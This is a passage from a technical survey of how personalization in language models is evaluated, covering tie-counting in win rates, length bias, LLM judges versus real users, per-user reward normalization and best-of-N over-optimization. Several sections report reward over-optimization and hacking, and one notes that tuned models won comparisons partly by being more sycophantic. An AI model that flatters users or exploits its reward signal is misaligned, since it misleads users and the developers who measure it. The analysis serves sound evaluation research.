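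GPT-4 rated 28% of comparisons as ties, and dropping them instead of counting each as half a win raises the gain from 7.1 points to 9.9. The effect is larger for some simulated users. For the one who wanted simple, detailed and unfriendly answers, the merged model had 20 wins, 7 losses and 23 ties, a win rate of 74% with ties dropped and 63% with ties counted as half a win.

If ties count as losses, a model compared with itself would score (1 − t)/2 rather than 50%, where t is the tie rate. In the GPT-4 comparisons, this is 36%. The 43.3% in the table is therefore a gain of about seven points, even though it is below 50%.

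Counting a tie as half a win is the better rule for estimating how much users gain on average, because somebody who sees no difference gains nothing. Dropping ties measures only how often the personalized model wins when the judge sees a difference. Either rule is acceptable if the developer publishes the numbers of wins, losses and ties, because readers can then calculate the other win rate. They can also check the headline figures. *Personalized Soups* reports in its main table that human judges gave the merged model a win rate of 62.5% against a model that simply had the user's preferences in its prompt, but the counts in its appendix give 55.1%.

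Researchers still report win rates that exclude ties, such as the "decided" win rate for image captions in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026). One annotator judged 100 pairs of captions as if they preferred the style of a picture book. The model fitted to that preference beat a model fitted to a magazine editor's style 89 to 5, with 6 ties. The decided win rate is 94.7%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 92.0%. Ties were rare, presumably because the two styles are so distinct, so excluding them makes little difference here. A more serious limitation is that the annotator was following an assigned preference and knew the research hypothesis.

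Changing how ties are counted cannot separate personalization from general quality. In *Personalized Soups*, GPT-4 also compared the unmodified model with one trained on general preferences. The trained model had no information about what the simulated users wanted, but it still won 55.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. This 5.5-point gain over an even split is more than half of the merged model's gain over the same baseline.

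### Which prompts to keep and whether to match length

Jang and colleagues selected 50 open-ended prompts and removed any wording that revealed how the user wanted the answer, such as a request for a simple explanation. The baseline therefore had no information about the simulated user's preferences. Real users often state their preferences in the prompt, and a non-personalized model can then follow them, so the gain from personalization would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

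Length is harder to deal with, because people tend to prefer longer responses and adaptation often changes the length. Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four opening responses each participant liked best. Responses from the tuned models averaged 355 characters, those from the unmodified model 306, and those from the model with a profile in its prompt 262. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. As a rough estimate, the tuned models' 49-character lead over the unmodified model would by itself multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25, which corresponds to a win rate of 55.5%.

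| Model | Share of first choices | Win rate against the unmodified model | Win rate expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with per-user vectors | 31.8% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The win rates in the third column are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper. By this estimate, response length accounts for about 80% of the pooled model's gain, 60% of the personal model's, and almost 90% of the prompted model's deficit. The paper's regressions are consistent with this. After adjusting for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage, the pooled model's advantage shrank more, and the prompted model's deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The prompted profiles may therefore have done badly mainly because they made the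 responses shorter.

A developer can control for length by giving both models the same word limit, by comparing only pairs of similar length, or by fitting a model of the form

log-odds of a win = a + b × (difference in length)

where a gives the win rate for responses of equal length. All three methods can overcorrect. A longer response may contain more useful information, and some users really do want more detail. If a system has learned that a user likes long answers, adjusting for length removes part of what it learned. The best approach is to report the win rate both with and without the adjustment.

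Matching length also does not remove other general effects of tuning. With length held constant, participants still rewarded the sycophancy and relationship-seeking that tuning had increased, and they rewarded specific responses even more. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with 2.3 more points on the 100-point preference rating. A model can therefore win comparisons by flattering its users more.

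### Answers with and without a user's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the kind of personalization that chat services now offer by having real users judge answers to their own questions. Participants ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to extract a profile and a list of recent queries, and added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved the nine most similar entries from these memories and had one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5) write two answers, one with the memories and one without.

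The model received one of three prompts for using the memories. The conservative prompt told it to use a memory only if that would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary prompt told it to personalize where relevant. The aggressive prompt told it to look for connections to the user's life in every query and to mention memories explicitly.

Participants saw the two answers side by side and chose one of five options, from "A much better" to "B much better" with "About the same" in the middle. After the researchers removed careless or incomplete work, 821 judgments from 87 people remained, including 148 ties. The first three columns of percentages below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them using the three tie rules. The rows for individual models cover ordinary prompting only.

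| Condition | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | Tie | Win rate, ties dropped | Ties halved | Ties as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative prompt | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% | 51.6% | 51.4% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Aggressive prompt | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% | 41.2% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% | 55.8% | 54.6% | 44.1% |
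| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% | 34.0% | 35.6% | 30.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 48.1% |

Under ordinary prompting, giving the model a user's memories produced no gain. Stronger personalization lowered the win rate, and the conservative prompt raised it only slightly above 50%. Dropping ties or counting each as half a win leads to the same conclusion in every row. Counting ties as losses puts all six rows below 50%, even for GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-5, whose personalized answers won more often than they lost.

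The differences between models are larger than the differences between prompts. When ties count as half a win, Claude-Opus-5 gained about six points from memories and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost about 14. A single average for "personalization" therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes. No weighted average of the three models' rows gives the row for the ordinary prompt. This inconsistency is unexplained, but the two sets of figures probably come from different subsets of the judgments.

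These percentages are hard to apply to everyday use because of how the study selected pairs. For each participant, the researchers generated 100 pairs, and an LLM ranked them by how much the two answers differed because of the memories. Participants judged only the top 15. This makes sense for a study of how people react to personalization, since researchers learn little from comparisons of nearly identical answers, but in ordinary use many more comparisons would end in ties. If, for example, the other 85 pairs were all ties, GPT-5.2's gain would fall from 4.6 points to 0.7 when each tie counts as half a win, but would stay at 5.8 when ties are dropped. A developer who selects pairs with large differences and drops ties can therefore report a substantial gain for a feature that most users would rarely notice.

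Much of what decided participants' choices had little to do with memory. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the choices from 12 features of each pair, using the 291 pairs on which participants had a clear preference. They excluded milder preferences because participants often reversed them when judging the same pair again. The strongest predictor was how many more headings the personalized answer had (standardized coefficient 0.65), followed by its relative length (0.57) and the relevance of the retrieved memories (0.39). Participants also favored personal assumptions that the memories justified and disliked assumptions that went beyond them.

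Headings and length tend to go together, so their separate coefficients may not be reliable. But the memory features clearly added some information. For new participants, features of form and general quality predicted 67.0% of choices, the three memory features alone predicted 62.5%, and all 12 together predicted 72.8%. Personalization therefore does affect what people choose, but a win rate alone can't show whether the memories or the layout made the difference.

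One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to separate the two. A participant with a presentation due the next afternoon asked when to set aside time to finish it. The personalized answer recommended starting at noon because, according to the participant's memories, they worked best then. The generic answer suggested late morning or early afternoon, and added a rehearsal in the evening and a final check the next day. The participant found the generic answer much better but gave no reason. They may have preferred its fuller plan or extra structure, or disliked the personalized answer's reference to their habits.

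### Judges in place of users

The same study measured how the win rate changes when a machine makes the choice. For each of the 291 clear-preference pairs, GPT-5.2 judged which response the user would prefer, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model, scored both responses. These pairs include no ties, so the tie rule doesn't affect the win rate.

| Who chose | Share choosing the answer with memories | Apparent gain |
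|---|---|---|
| The users | 45.0% | −5.0 points |
| GPT-5.2, shown the memories | 67.2% | +17.2 |
| Reward model, shown the memories | 81.1% | +31.1 |
| Reward model, not shown the memories | 19.6% | −30.4 |

A developer who relied on either automated judge when it was shown the memories would have reported a large gain, but the users' own choices show a small loss. Judges tend to reward visible personalization. Hiding the memories from the reward model doesn't solve the problem, because it then rejects the personalized answers far more often than users do. Removing them changed the win rate it gave the same responses by more than 60 points.

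GPT-5.2 and the reward model also predicted individual choices poorly. GPT-5.2 agreed with the users on about 58% of pairs, and the reward model on 53% with the memories and 59% without them. Always guessing that the user preferred the generic answer would have been right 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose the same response in both presentation orders for 78% of pairs, so a judge can be fairly consistent and still often disagree with users.

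The users' 45.0% is below half because of the mix of models. The paper's accuracy figures for each model imply that users chose the personalized answer in about 76% of the clear pairs from Claude-Opus-5, 52% of those from GPT-5.2 and 29% of those from Gemini-3.1-Pro. Nearly half of the pairs came from Gemini-3.1-Pro. If each model had equal weight, the average would be about 52%. The mix can't explain why the judges chose the personalized answer so much more often than the users did, since both judged the same pairs.

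Balepur and colleagues found a similar gap with MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on the scientific literature. It infers a profile from papers the user selects. When the user asks a question, the tool proposes "actions", such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report that carries out the ones the user approves. To test the tool without people, the researchers paired research questions with synthetic users, each represented by papers from a real first author. They gave an LLM judge the user's profile and had it choose between actions written with and without that profile. The personalized actions won 91.3% to 94.7% of the time, depending on which of four models wrote them.

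In a first study, however, five real users liked about 60% of the actions, whether personalized or generic. One of the researchers labeled a sample without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it 93.3% of the time, so the judge was not simply making mistakes. A better explanation is that the judge measured whether the actions matched the profile, which they did, while the users cared about whether the actions would help with their question. There was some sign of this in the automatic tests, where between 72% and 84% of personalized actions were consistent with the user's question, compared with 89% to 94% of generic ones.

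All five users preferred the personalized reports to generic ones, but the comparison had several weaknesses. The users had chosen the actions themselves, and the personalized reports highlighted the passages that carried them out, so they could all tell which reports were personalized. The personalized version also ran several searches for each question, while the generic version ran one. Any of these factors could make a report seem better, and five users are too few to separate their effects.

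The researchers then interviewed 21 other users of similar tools for 90 minutes each. These users were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and passages they judged. This doesn't measure the gain from personalization, because they had no generic version to compare with. Their most common complaints about actions were that they were too narrow (44%) or strayed from the question (24%).

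The researchers also tested whether LLM judges could have predicted these complaints. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, so a judge that always guessed "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four judges received the same material as the users and six worked examples, but none did significantly better than always guessing "satisfied". Other prompts didn't help, although a model trained on real users' feedback might do better. The judges' win rates of over 90% therefore didn't show whether users would be satisfied.

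### Whether people rate a response higher when they know it is personalized

Blinding is difficult in this field because users can recognize a personalized response when it mentions their job or dog. If people rate a response more highly merely because they believe a model tailored it to them, first-person win rates will be inflated. A direct test would show two groups the same response and tell only one group that it was personalized. The closest experiments each differ from this design in some way.

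Labels affect how people see a model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models and a description that matched, overstated or understated what the model could do. Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work. These descriptions were about capability, though, and a claim of personalization might work differently.

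An earlier experiment, described in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), tested something closer to a personalization label. Researchers told one group that a system for helping with word puzzles was adaptive and told another group that it was not. The first group expected better performance. Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinion of a model improved or worsened according to whether it met their expectations, so a "personalized" label could also lead to disappointment.

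Studies of actual personalization show little sign of a general improvement. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had the results of a detailed survey, and a control group's had neither. The personalized groups rated their model as much more personalized than the control group did (by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations), but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. After the first day's conversation, they were less inclined than the control group to follow the advice, although the model that used conversation summaries did not have any yet. The researchers suggest that this model's different instructions may explain the result.

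Each participant in that study used only one version, so a side-by-side comparison might reveal smaller differences. Still, the effects on competence and appropriateness were all below a tenth of a standard deviation, which suggests that people don't strongly favor responses just for looking personal. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI advice on decisions. When the AI used information about people's situations, their decisions changed, but of eight measures of how they saw the AI, only their sense of being influenced by it rose. Adapting the style of the advice had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures.

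Telling people about personalization can also have drawbacks. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), participants wrote with AI suggestions. One group knew that their suggestions drew only on passages they had highlighted, and the other knew that theirs drew on the full texts. Personalization reduced people's sense of autonomy and ownership of their writing. The suggestions themselves differed between the groups, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing about the personalization from the effect of the personalization itself.

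People may also believe that a response is personalized because they like it, whether or not it is. In the blinded comparison by Kirk and colleagues, participants picked both the response they preferred and the one that felt most personalized, and these were the same in 79.4% of trials. Actual personalization doesn't seem to explain this overlap, because the model with the user's profile in its prompt felt the least personalized of the four, behind even the unmodified model, which had no information about the user.

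The memory study partly tests whether people in side-by-side comparisons favor an answer because they know it is personalized. Participants were told that the two answers differed in how they used memory, but not which was which, and many must have recognized their own details. Under ordinary prompting, they still chose the answer without memories slightly more often. If knowing about personalization made an answer more appealing, the effect was too weak to make the answer with memories win.

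## Per-user reward scores

A developer who has no users to ask can score the adapted and baseline responses with a per-user reward model and report the difference between the two averages. Scoring takes little compute, so researchers can evaluate thousands of simulated users in one run. But the units of the score differ between users, and developers often use the same reward model to select the adapted responses or to train the model that writes them. In that case, the measured gain can be large even if the reward model has learned nothing about the user.

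### How developers build a per-user reward

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model on real choices. The developer learns a shared part from a group of training users, then fits only a small user-specific part, often a short vector, to each new user's preference pairs. In the paper's version of PRISM, new users supplied an average of 14.5 pairs each, and some had to be kept for testing.

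Simulated users need no pairs at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, the benchmark behind the Personal-LLM data in earlier sections, took ten published reward models and defined each simulated user as a weighted mix of them:

R(x, y, u) = w₁ × RM₁(x, y) + w₂ × RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀(x, y)

Each user's weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to one. Its setting α controls how evenly the weight spreads. With a very small α, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population splits into ten types. With a large α, everyone's weights are similar and the users mostly agree. α therefore determines how much room there is for personalization. At the values the researchers chose, the most popular of eight responses won a majority of users on only about half of the prompts. When they instead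 had a single reward model score the responses on behalf of 1,000 written personas, the most popular response won a majority on close to 90% of the prompts.

Taken together, the simulated users' answers to opinion surveys were closer to the US public's than those of any language model in an earlier study. This is little evidence that any one simulated user behaves like a person, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users do. They defend the benchmark as a hard test for comparing methods, which is reasonable, but nobody knows how much a real user would benefit from a one-point gain in such a reward.

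Their own experiment also shows how a general improvement can raise the score. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model examples of responses that a simulated user had ranked best or worst, then scored its new responses with that user's formula. Every kind of example raised the reward, including worst-ranked responses falsely labeled as the user's favorites. The researchers attribute this to the Llama model imitating the examples, which all came from stronger models. The mislabeled examples would make a better baseline than no examples, because they provide the same good writing with the wrong information about the user.

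### Why raw scores cannot be averaged across users

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of a reward arbitrary, and Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that it can differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting the baseline's score for the same prompt and user removes the effect of the zero point, but subtracting the baseline's average from the adapted model's does not if the two averages cover different prompts or users. The arbitrary zero point also makes percentage gains meaningless. A rise from 40 to 45 is a gain of 12.5%, but if the developer adds 100 to every reward, the same improvement is a gain of 3.6%.

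Subtraction does not correct the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gaps between rewards reflect how predictable a user's choices are, not necessarily how much the user cares. With few pairs, the gaps may not reflect predictability either. If the reward model can fit all of a user's training choices, training keeps widening the gaps to bring the predicted probabilities closer to 100%, until a penalty or a time limit stops it. Reward models trained in other ways, for example to predict ratings, have different units.

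Suppose that Ana's reward model gives the baseline's responses an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Ben's gives them an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer tries two ways of personalizing:

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, raw reward | 40 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Method 1, raw reward | 45 | 0.5 | 22.75 |
| Method 2, raw reward | 42 | 2 | 22 |
| Method 1, normalized gain | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 |
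| Method 2, normalized gain | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Method 1, predicted win probability | 62% | 27% | 45% |
| Method 2, predicted win probability | 55% | 88% | 72% |

Method 1 has the higher raw average, but only because Ana's reward scores are larger. It improves Ana's responses slightly and makes Ben's clearly worse.

Normalizing divides each user's gain by the standard deviation of that user's scores for the baseline's responses:

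normalized gain = (r(adapted) − r(baseline)) / SD(u)

Dividing each user's scores by their standard deviation gives every user the same spread, so a user who barely cares which response they get counts as much as one with strong preferences. If a user's standard deviation is close to zero, the division also turns tiny errors into large gains or losses.

The other remedy converts the difference into the probability that the user would choose the adapted response:

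P(adapted wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u) × (r(adapted) − r(baseline)))

β(u) converts the user's reward units into the units of the Bradley-Terry formula. The table assumes that one standard deviation equals one such unit. In practice, the developer should fit β(u) to choices held out from the reward model's training, because an overfitted model gives probabilities that are too extreme. Averaging probabilities keeps one user with an odd scale from dominating the result, because no user can contribute more than 100%. A cruder option is to count how often the adapted response gets the higher score, which needs no scale.

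### When the reported score is also the target

Neither remedy helps if the developer has already used the reward model to produce the responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this on paper titles. Their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, gives a language model a researcher's abstract and compares the title it writes with the researcher's own. Each reward model guided the writing: at every step, the system took the most probable next tokens and chose the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward. The same reward model then compared the guided title with an unguided one. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter language model, with word overlap measured by ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

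| What guided the title | Uses information about the user | Win rate on its own score | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | no | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM, a pooled model that scores each token | no | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe, alternating training | yes | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| LoRe | yes | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Small network for each user | yes | 69.9% | 45.9 |
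| Variational preference learning | yes | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's choices, no reward model | yes | – | 48.9 |

GenARM's titles beat the unguided ones 99.8% of the time on GenARM's own score, but were slightly less similar to the researchers' actual titles. The second version of LoRe won 96.3% of the time, but overlap with the researchers' titles fell by more than four points, although its results varied widely between runs. Across the methods, win rate was weakly negatively correlated with overlap at all four model sizes.

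Even the small improvements may not come from the rewards. The pooled model, LoRe and the per-user networks had almost exactly the same overlap scores, both here and at the three smaller sizes, so their half-point lead over unguided writing probably comes from the decoding procedure they share.

Overlap with a single title is a narrow measure, since a researcher might be equally happy with a different title. But it can show improvement, because it rose by 3.4 points when the prompt included examples of the user's past choices. Some of that gain may come from shared vocabulary, since the system picked examples on similar topics.

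### A best-of-16 example

Selection alone can produce this kind of inflation. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose each response has a true value V to the user, and the reward model's score is R = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer generates 16 responses, keeps the one with the highest R and reports its average score as the gain.

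1. The variances add up, so R has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average.
3. The measured gain is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
4. Since V and E vary equally, half of any high score is true value on average and half is error. The true gain is 1.25.

Selecting with a perfect reward model would have gained 1.77. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) derives that, in general, the true gain is approximately the gain from perfect selection multiplied by the correlation between the reward and the true value. The correlation here is 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.77 is about 1.25 again.

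The same calculation for other sizes of error shows what happens as the reward model gets worse:

| Variance of the error | Measured gain | True gain | Win rate on the reward model's score | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 94% | 72% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 94% | 66% |

The measured gain rises with the error while the true gain falls. Dividing by the standard deviation of R hides this without fixing it, because the measured gain is then 1.77 in every row. The win rate on the reward model's own score doesn't change either, because the best of 16 responses outscores a seventeenth from the same source with probability 16/17, or 94%, even if the scores are random numbers.

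Real reward models may do worse than the example suggests, because it assumes that errors are no more serious for good responses than for poor ones. Zhang and He note that differences between high-scoring responses are usually harder to learn. Best-of-N selection has to choose among those high-scoring responses.

### Less data, larger errors

One choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. Many different reward functions fit a dozen of a user's choices equally well, and the one that training finds can be wrong about most new responses. Cai and colleagues warn that personalized rewards are easier to exploit than general ones because they rest on limited and often narrow feedback. *P-GenRM* also identifies new users with little feedback as a persistent weakness of personalized reward models.

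Zhang and He measured the effect with news headlines. They trained a separate reward model for each of 30 journalists with long histories and had it choose among up to 30 generated headlines. A headline's true value was its word overlap with the one the journalist had written, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. Random selection scored about 0.128.

| Share of each user's data | Correlation with the true value | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
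|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 0.92 | – | – | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the data, choosing from 30 headlines gave worse results than choosing from five, presumably because the larger set included more headlines that the reward model overrated. The full-data result may come from a separate run, so the size of the last jump, to the full data, is uncertain.

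The correlations look surprisingly high next to such small gains because they are calculated across all articles. A reward model can score higher by recognizing which articles have predictable headlines, but this doesn't help it choose between headlines for the same article. With all the data, the effective correlation for choosing between candidates was only 0.47. Developers who use the rule from the best-of-16 example should therefore calculate the correlation within each prompt.

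Zhang and He trace the lost gain to two kinds of failure. For some users, the reward is nearly constant and selection is close to random. On some prompts, the reward ranks the candidates backwards, so that selection makes the response worse. If α is now the share of users with near-constant rewards and β the share of prompts ranked backwards, then

effective correlation = (1 − α) × [(1 − β) × ρ₊ − β × |ρ₋|]

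where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the other prompts and on the backward ones. For ordinary per-user reward models on the headline task, this is 0.80 × (0.67 × 0.273 − 0.33 × 0.202) = 0.09, so selection should capture about 9% of the possible gain. A pooled reward model should capture about 2%.

The training method matters as well as the amount of data. When Zhang and He also trained the per-user models to estimate their own uncertainty, which reduces the influence of examples they can't fit, the near-constant rewards disappeared. Averaged over five writing tasks, the share of prompts ranked backwards fell from 25% to 6%, and the effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. But these users had unusually long histories, and Zhang and He exclude new users from the method's scope.

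### Scoring with a separate reward model

The usual remedy for over-optimization is to choose the response with one reward model and score it with another. In the best-of-16 example, a second reward model with independent errors would give the chosen response an average score of 1.25, which is the true gain. The second model's errors average out because they did not influence the choice.

Reward models with independent errors are hard to get. If the two models share half of their error variance, the second model's average score is 1.87, and half of the inflation remains. Reward models trained on the same user's pairs will share errors caused by whatever was unusual about those pairs, and models built on the same language model may both overrate long responses. In the basic setup of *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, the reward model that picks responses is trained on 10% of a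 preference dataset, and the one that scores them is trained on the whole dataset, including that 10%. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), combining several reward models makes the reward more robust but leaves some blind spots that a model can exploit.

A second metric is more informative the less it resembles the first. Ma and colleagues trained a small model to choose responses by one measure of word overlap and checked it with another, BLEU, but both measures compare the response with the same reference text. Zhang and He instead checked their headlines with a measure of similarity in meaning. Their ordinary per-user reward models raised word overlap from about 0.128 to 0.139 but lowered similarity in meaning from 0.372 to 0.362, so the gain was probably specific to the training metric. The models that estimated their uncertainty improved both measures, closing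 about half of the gap on each between random selection and selection by actual word overlap.

A held-out reward model for each user also needs its own pairs, and splitting 14 pairs between two models makes both worse. Even a perfect second model would not show whether the gain is user-specific, because a response that everybody likes scores well on both models.

### The part of the score that all users share

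Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, measured what happens when training can raise a personalized score through the part of it that is shared across users. They trained a small language model to recommend the next product to Amazon customers from their purchase histories. After ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a separate recommender gave a reward for each product the model proposed. They had trained this recommender on customers' histories and then left it unchanged.

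They split the reward for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

The item mean m(i) is the item's average score over 4,000 sampled customer histories, so it is the same for every user. The residual ε(u, i) is user u's score for the item minus m(i). The same starting model was trained separately on the full score, the item mean alone, and the residual alone. Each trained model was then evaluated by counting the different products it ranked first across all test users. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next purchase was among the model's top ten products.

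| Reward used in training | Beauty: distinct top items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct top items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Residual only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Residual divided by the item's standard deviation | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

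Training on the full score made the recommendations much more alike, even though the score was personalized. When the separate recommender ranked the items directly, it put 3,407 different items first across the beauty customers, so the score did contain information about individual users. Training with random rewards left the number of distinct items almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. The recommendations became more alike as the item mean was given more weight. On the beauty data, there were 1,830 distinct items with no weight on the item mean, 837 with the normal weight and 358 with double the weight.

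A likely reason is that the item mean gives the model the same incentive for every user, while an item's residuals average to zero across users. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to recommend items that score well with everyone. This can be hard to see in the average hit rate, which barely changed under the full score on the beauty data. But across the study's settings, the hit rate for users whose next purchase was a moderately popular item fell by 9% to 56%.

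The residual did not always restore the original variety. In the table, the model names each product with a sequence of descriptive tokens. When each product instead had its own single token, the full score again reduced the number of distinct items. The residual alone left 829 distinct items for beauty, compared with 857 at the start, and 266 for sports, compared with 463. Li and colleagues also caution that their experiments don't show how much of the original collapse the item mean caused. More variety isn't necessarily better for users, as the slightly lower hit rate for beauty shows.

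The split itself carries over to text. For any per-user reward, a developer can write

r(x, y, u) = m(x, y) + d(x, y, u)

where m is the average reward that a fixed group of users would give the response. The gain in m estimates the general-quality part, and the gain in d the user-specific part. This is a swapped-profile test with other people's reward functions in place of their profiles. It costs little when users differ only by a short vector, because the reward model can process a response once and then apply everyone's vector to the result. The developer should normalize the users' scores first, or the person with the largest scale will dominate m.

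No one has tested whether training on a per-user text reward also makes a chatbot's answers more alike. Li and colleagues could compute each mean once because a shop has a fixed list of products, but a language model keeps writing new responses, and there is no simple way to count the distinct ones. Training on d alone would also be risky. In text, much of m reflects accuracy and clarity, so a model trained without it might write responses that suit the user's tastes but are wrong or unclear. The residual d also contains the errors in each user's reward function. Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal part of their reward models added almost nothing to accuracy in predicting real users' choices, so d could be mostly noise on such data. It is safer to report the gains in m and d separately and train on both.

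### From accurate reward models to better responses

Since a smaller error means a larger true gain, the reward models that predict choices best should also produce the best responses. *Personalized RewardBench* tested this with six published reward models and a language model with half a billion parameters. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to every question. In another, each was used to train the language model by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge scored the resulting responses from 0 to 1 against each user's rubric. Before reinforcement learning, the language model averaged 0.136.

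| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

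The most accurate reward model came first in both experiments, but the least accurate came second in both. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Removing just the smallest InternLM2 model would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90.

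The paper nevertheless calls the correlation strong and the rankings statistically robust, because each accuracy is measured on about 1,000 pairs. That many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but there are still only six reward models to correlate across. The correlations are higher than those for two older sets of personalized pairs (0.03 to 0.14), but six models are too few to establish that difference either.

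Rezk and colleagues used other methods and data and found a similarly weak link between a reward model's accuracy and how closely the text generated with it matches the real text. On paper titles, the pooled reward model was 85% accurate and LoRe was 66% accurate, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones.

The reward models differed much more under stronger optimization. All six improved on the untrained model when used only to pick the best of 16 responses. With reinforcement learning, two did better still, but two others left the language model worse than the untrained one. Training with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model lowered the language model's score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.007. Best-of-16 can only choose among responses the untrained model would write, whereas reinforcement learning can move the model toward text that no longer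 resembles them. Training also omitted the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Over-optimization is probably the cause, although reinforcement learning can also fail for other reasons. The failure was not predictable from benchmark accuracy, since the InternLM2 model was only one point less accurate than the smallest Skywork model, which raised the average score when used for training.

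None of the six reward models received information about the users. The rise from 0.136 to 0.333 with the best reward model is therefore entirely a general improvement, even though the judge scored each response against an individual user's rubric.

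## Ratings of how well a response fits a stated profile

The rubric scores in that last experiment are an example of the fourth metric, profile fit. Profile fit is easy to measure because no user has to take part. It measures how well a response matches a description of the user, so it seems to capture personalization directly, but a response can match the description without the user liking it any better.

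### How a judge scores fit

The developer gives a judge three texts: a profile or rubric p, the prompt x and the response y. The judge returns a number J(p, x, y), and the developer averages these numbers over n cases:

Profile fit = (1/n) × Σ J(p, x, y)

Studies differ in their rating scale and in what they ask the judge to score. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) pairs user profiles with questions from URS Bench, a collection of real users' queries. Its judge gives each response a single score from 1 to 10, which covers criteria such as user satisfaction and factuality. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark of 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences in total. Its judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on three separate criteria and gives a reason for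 each score.

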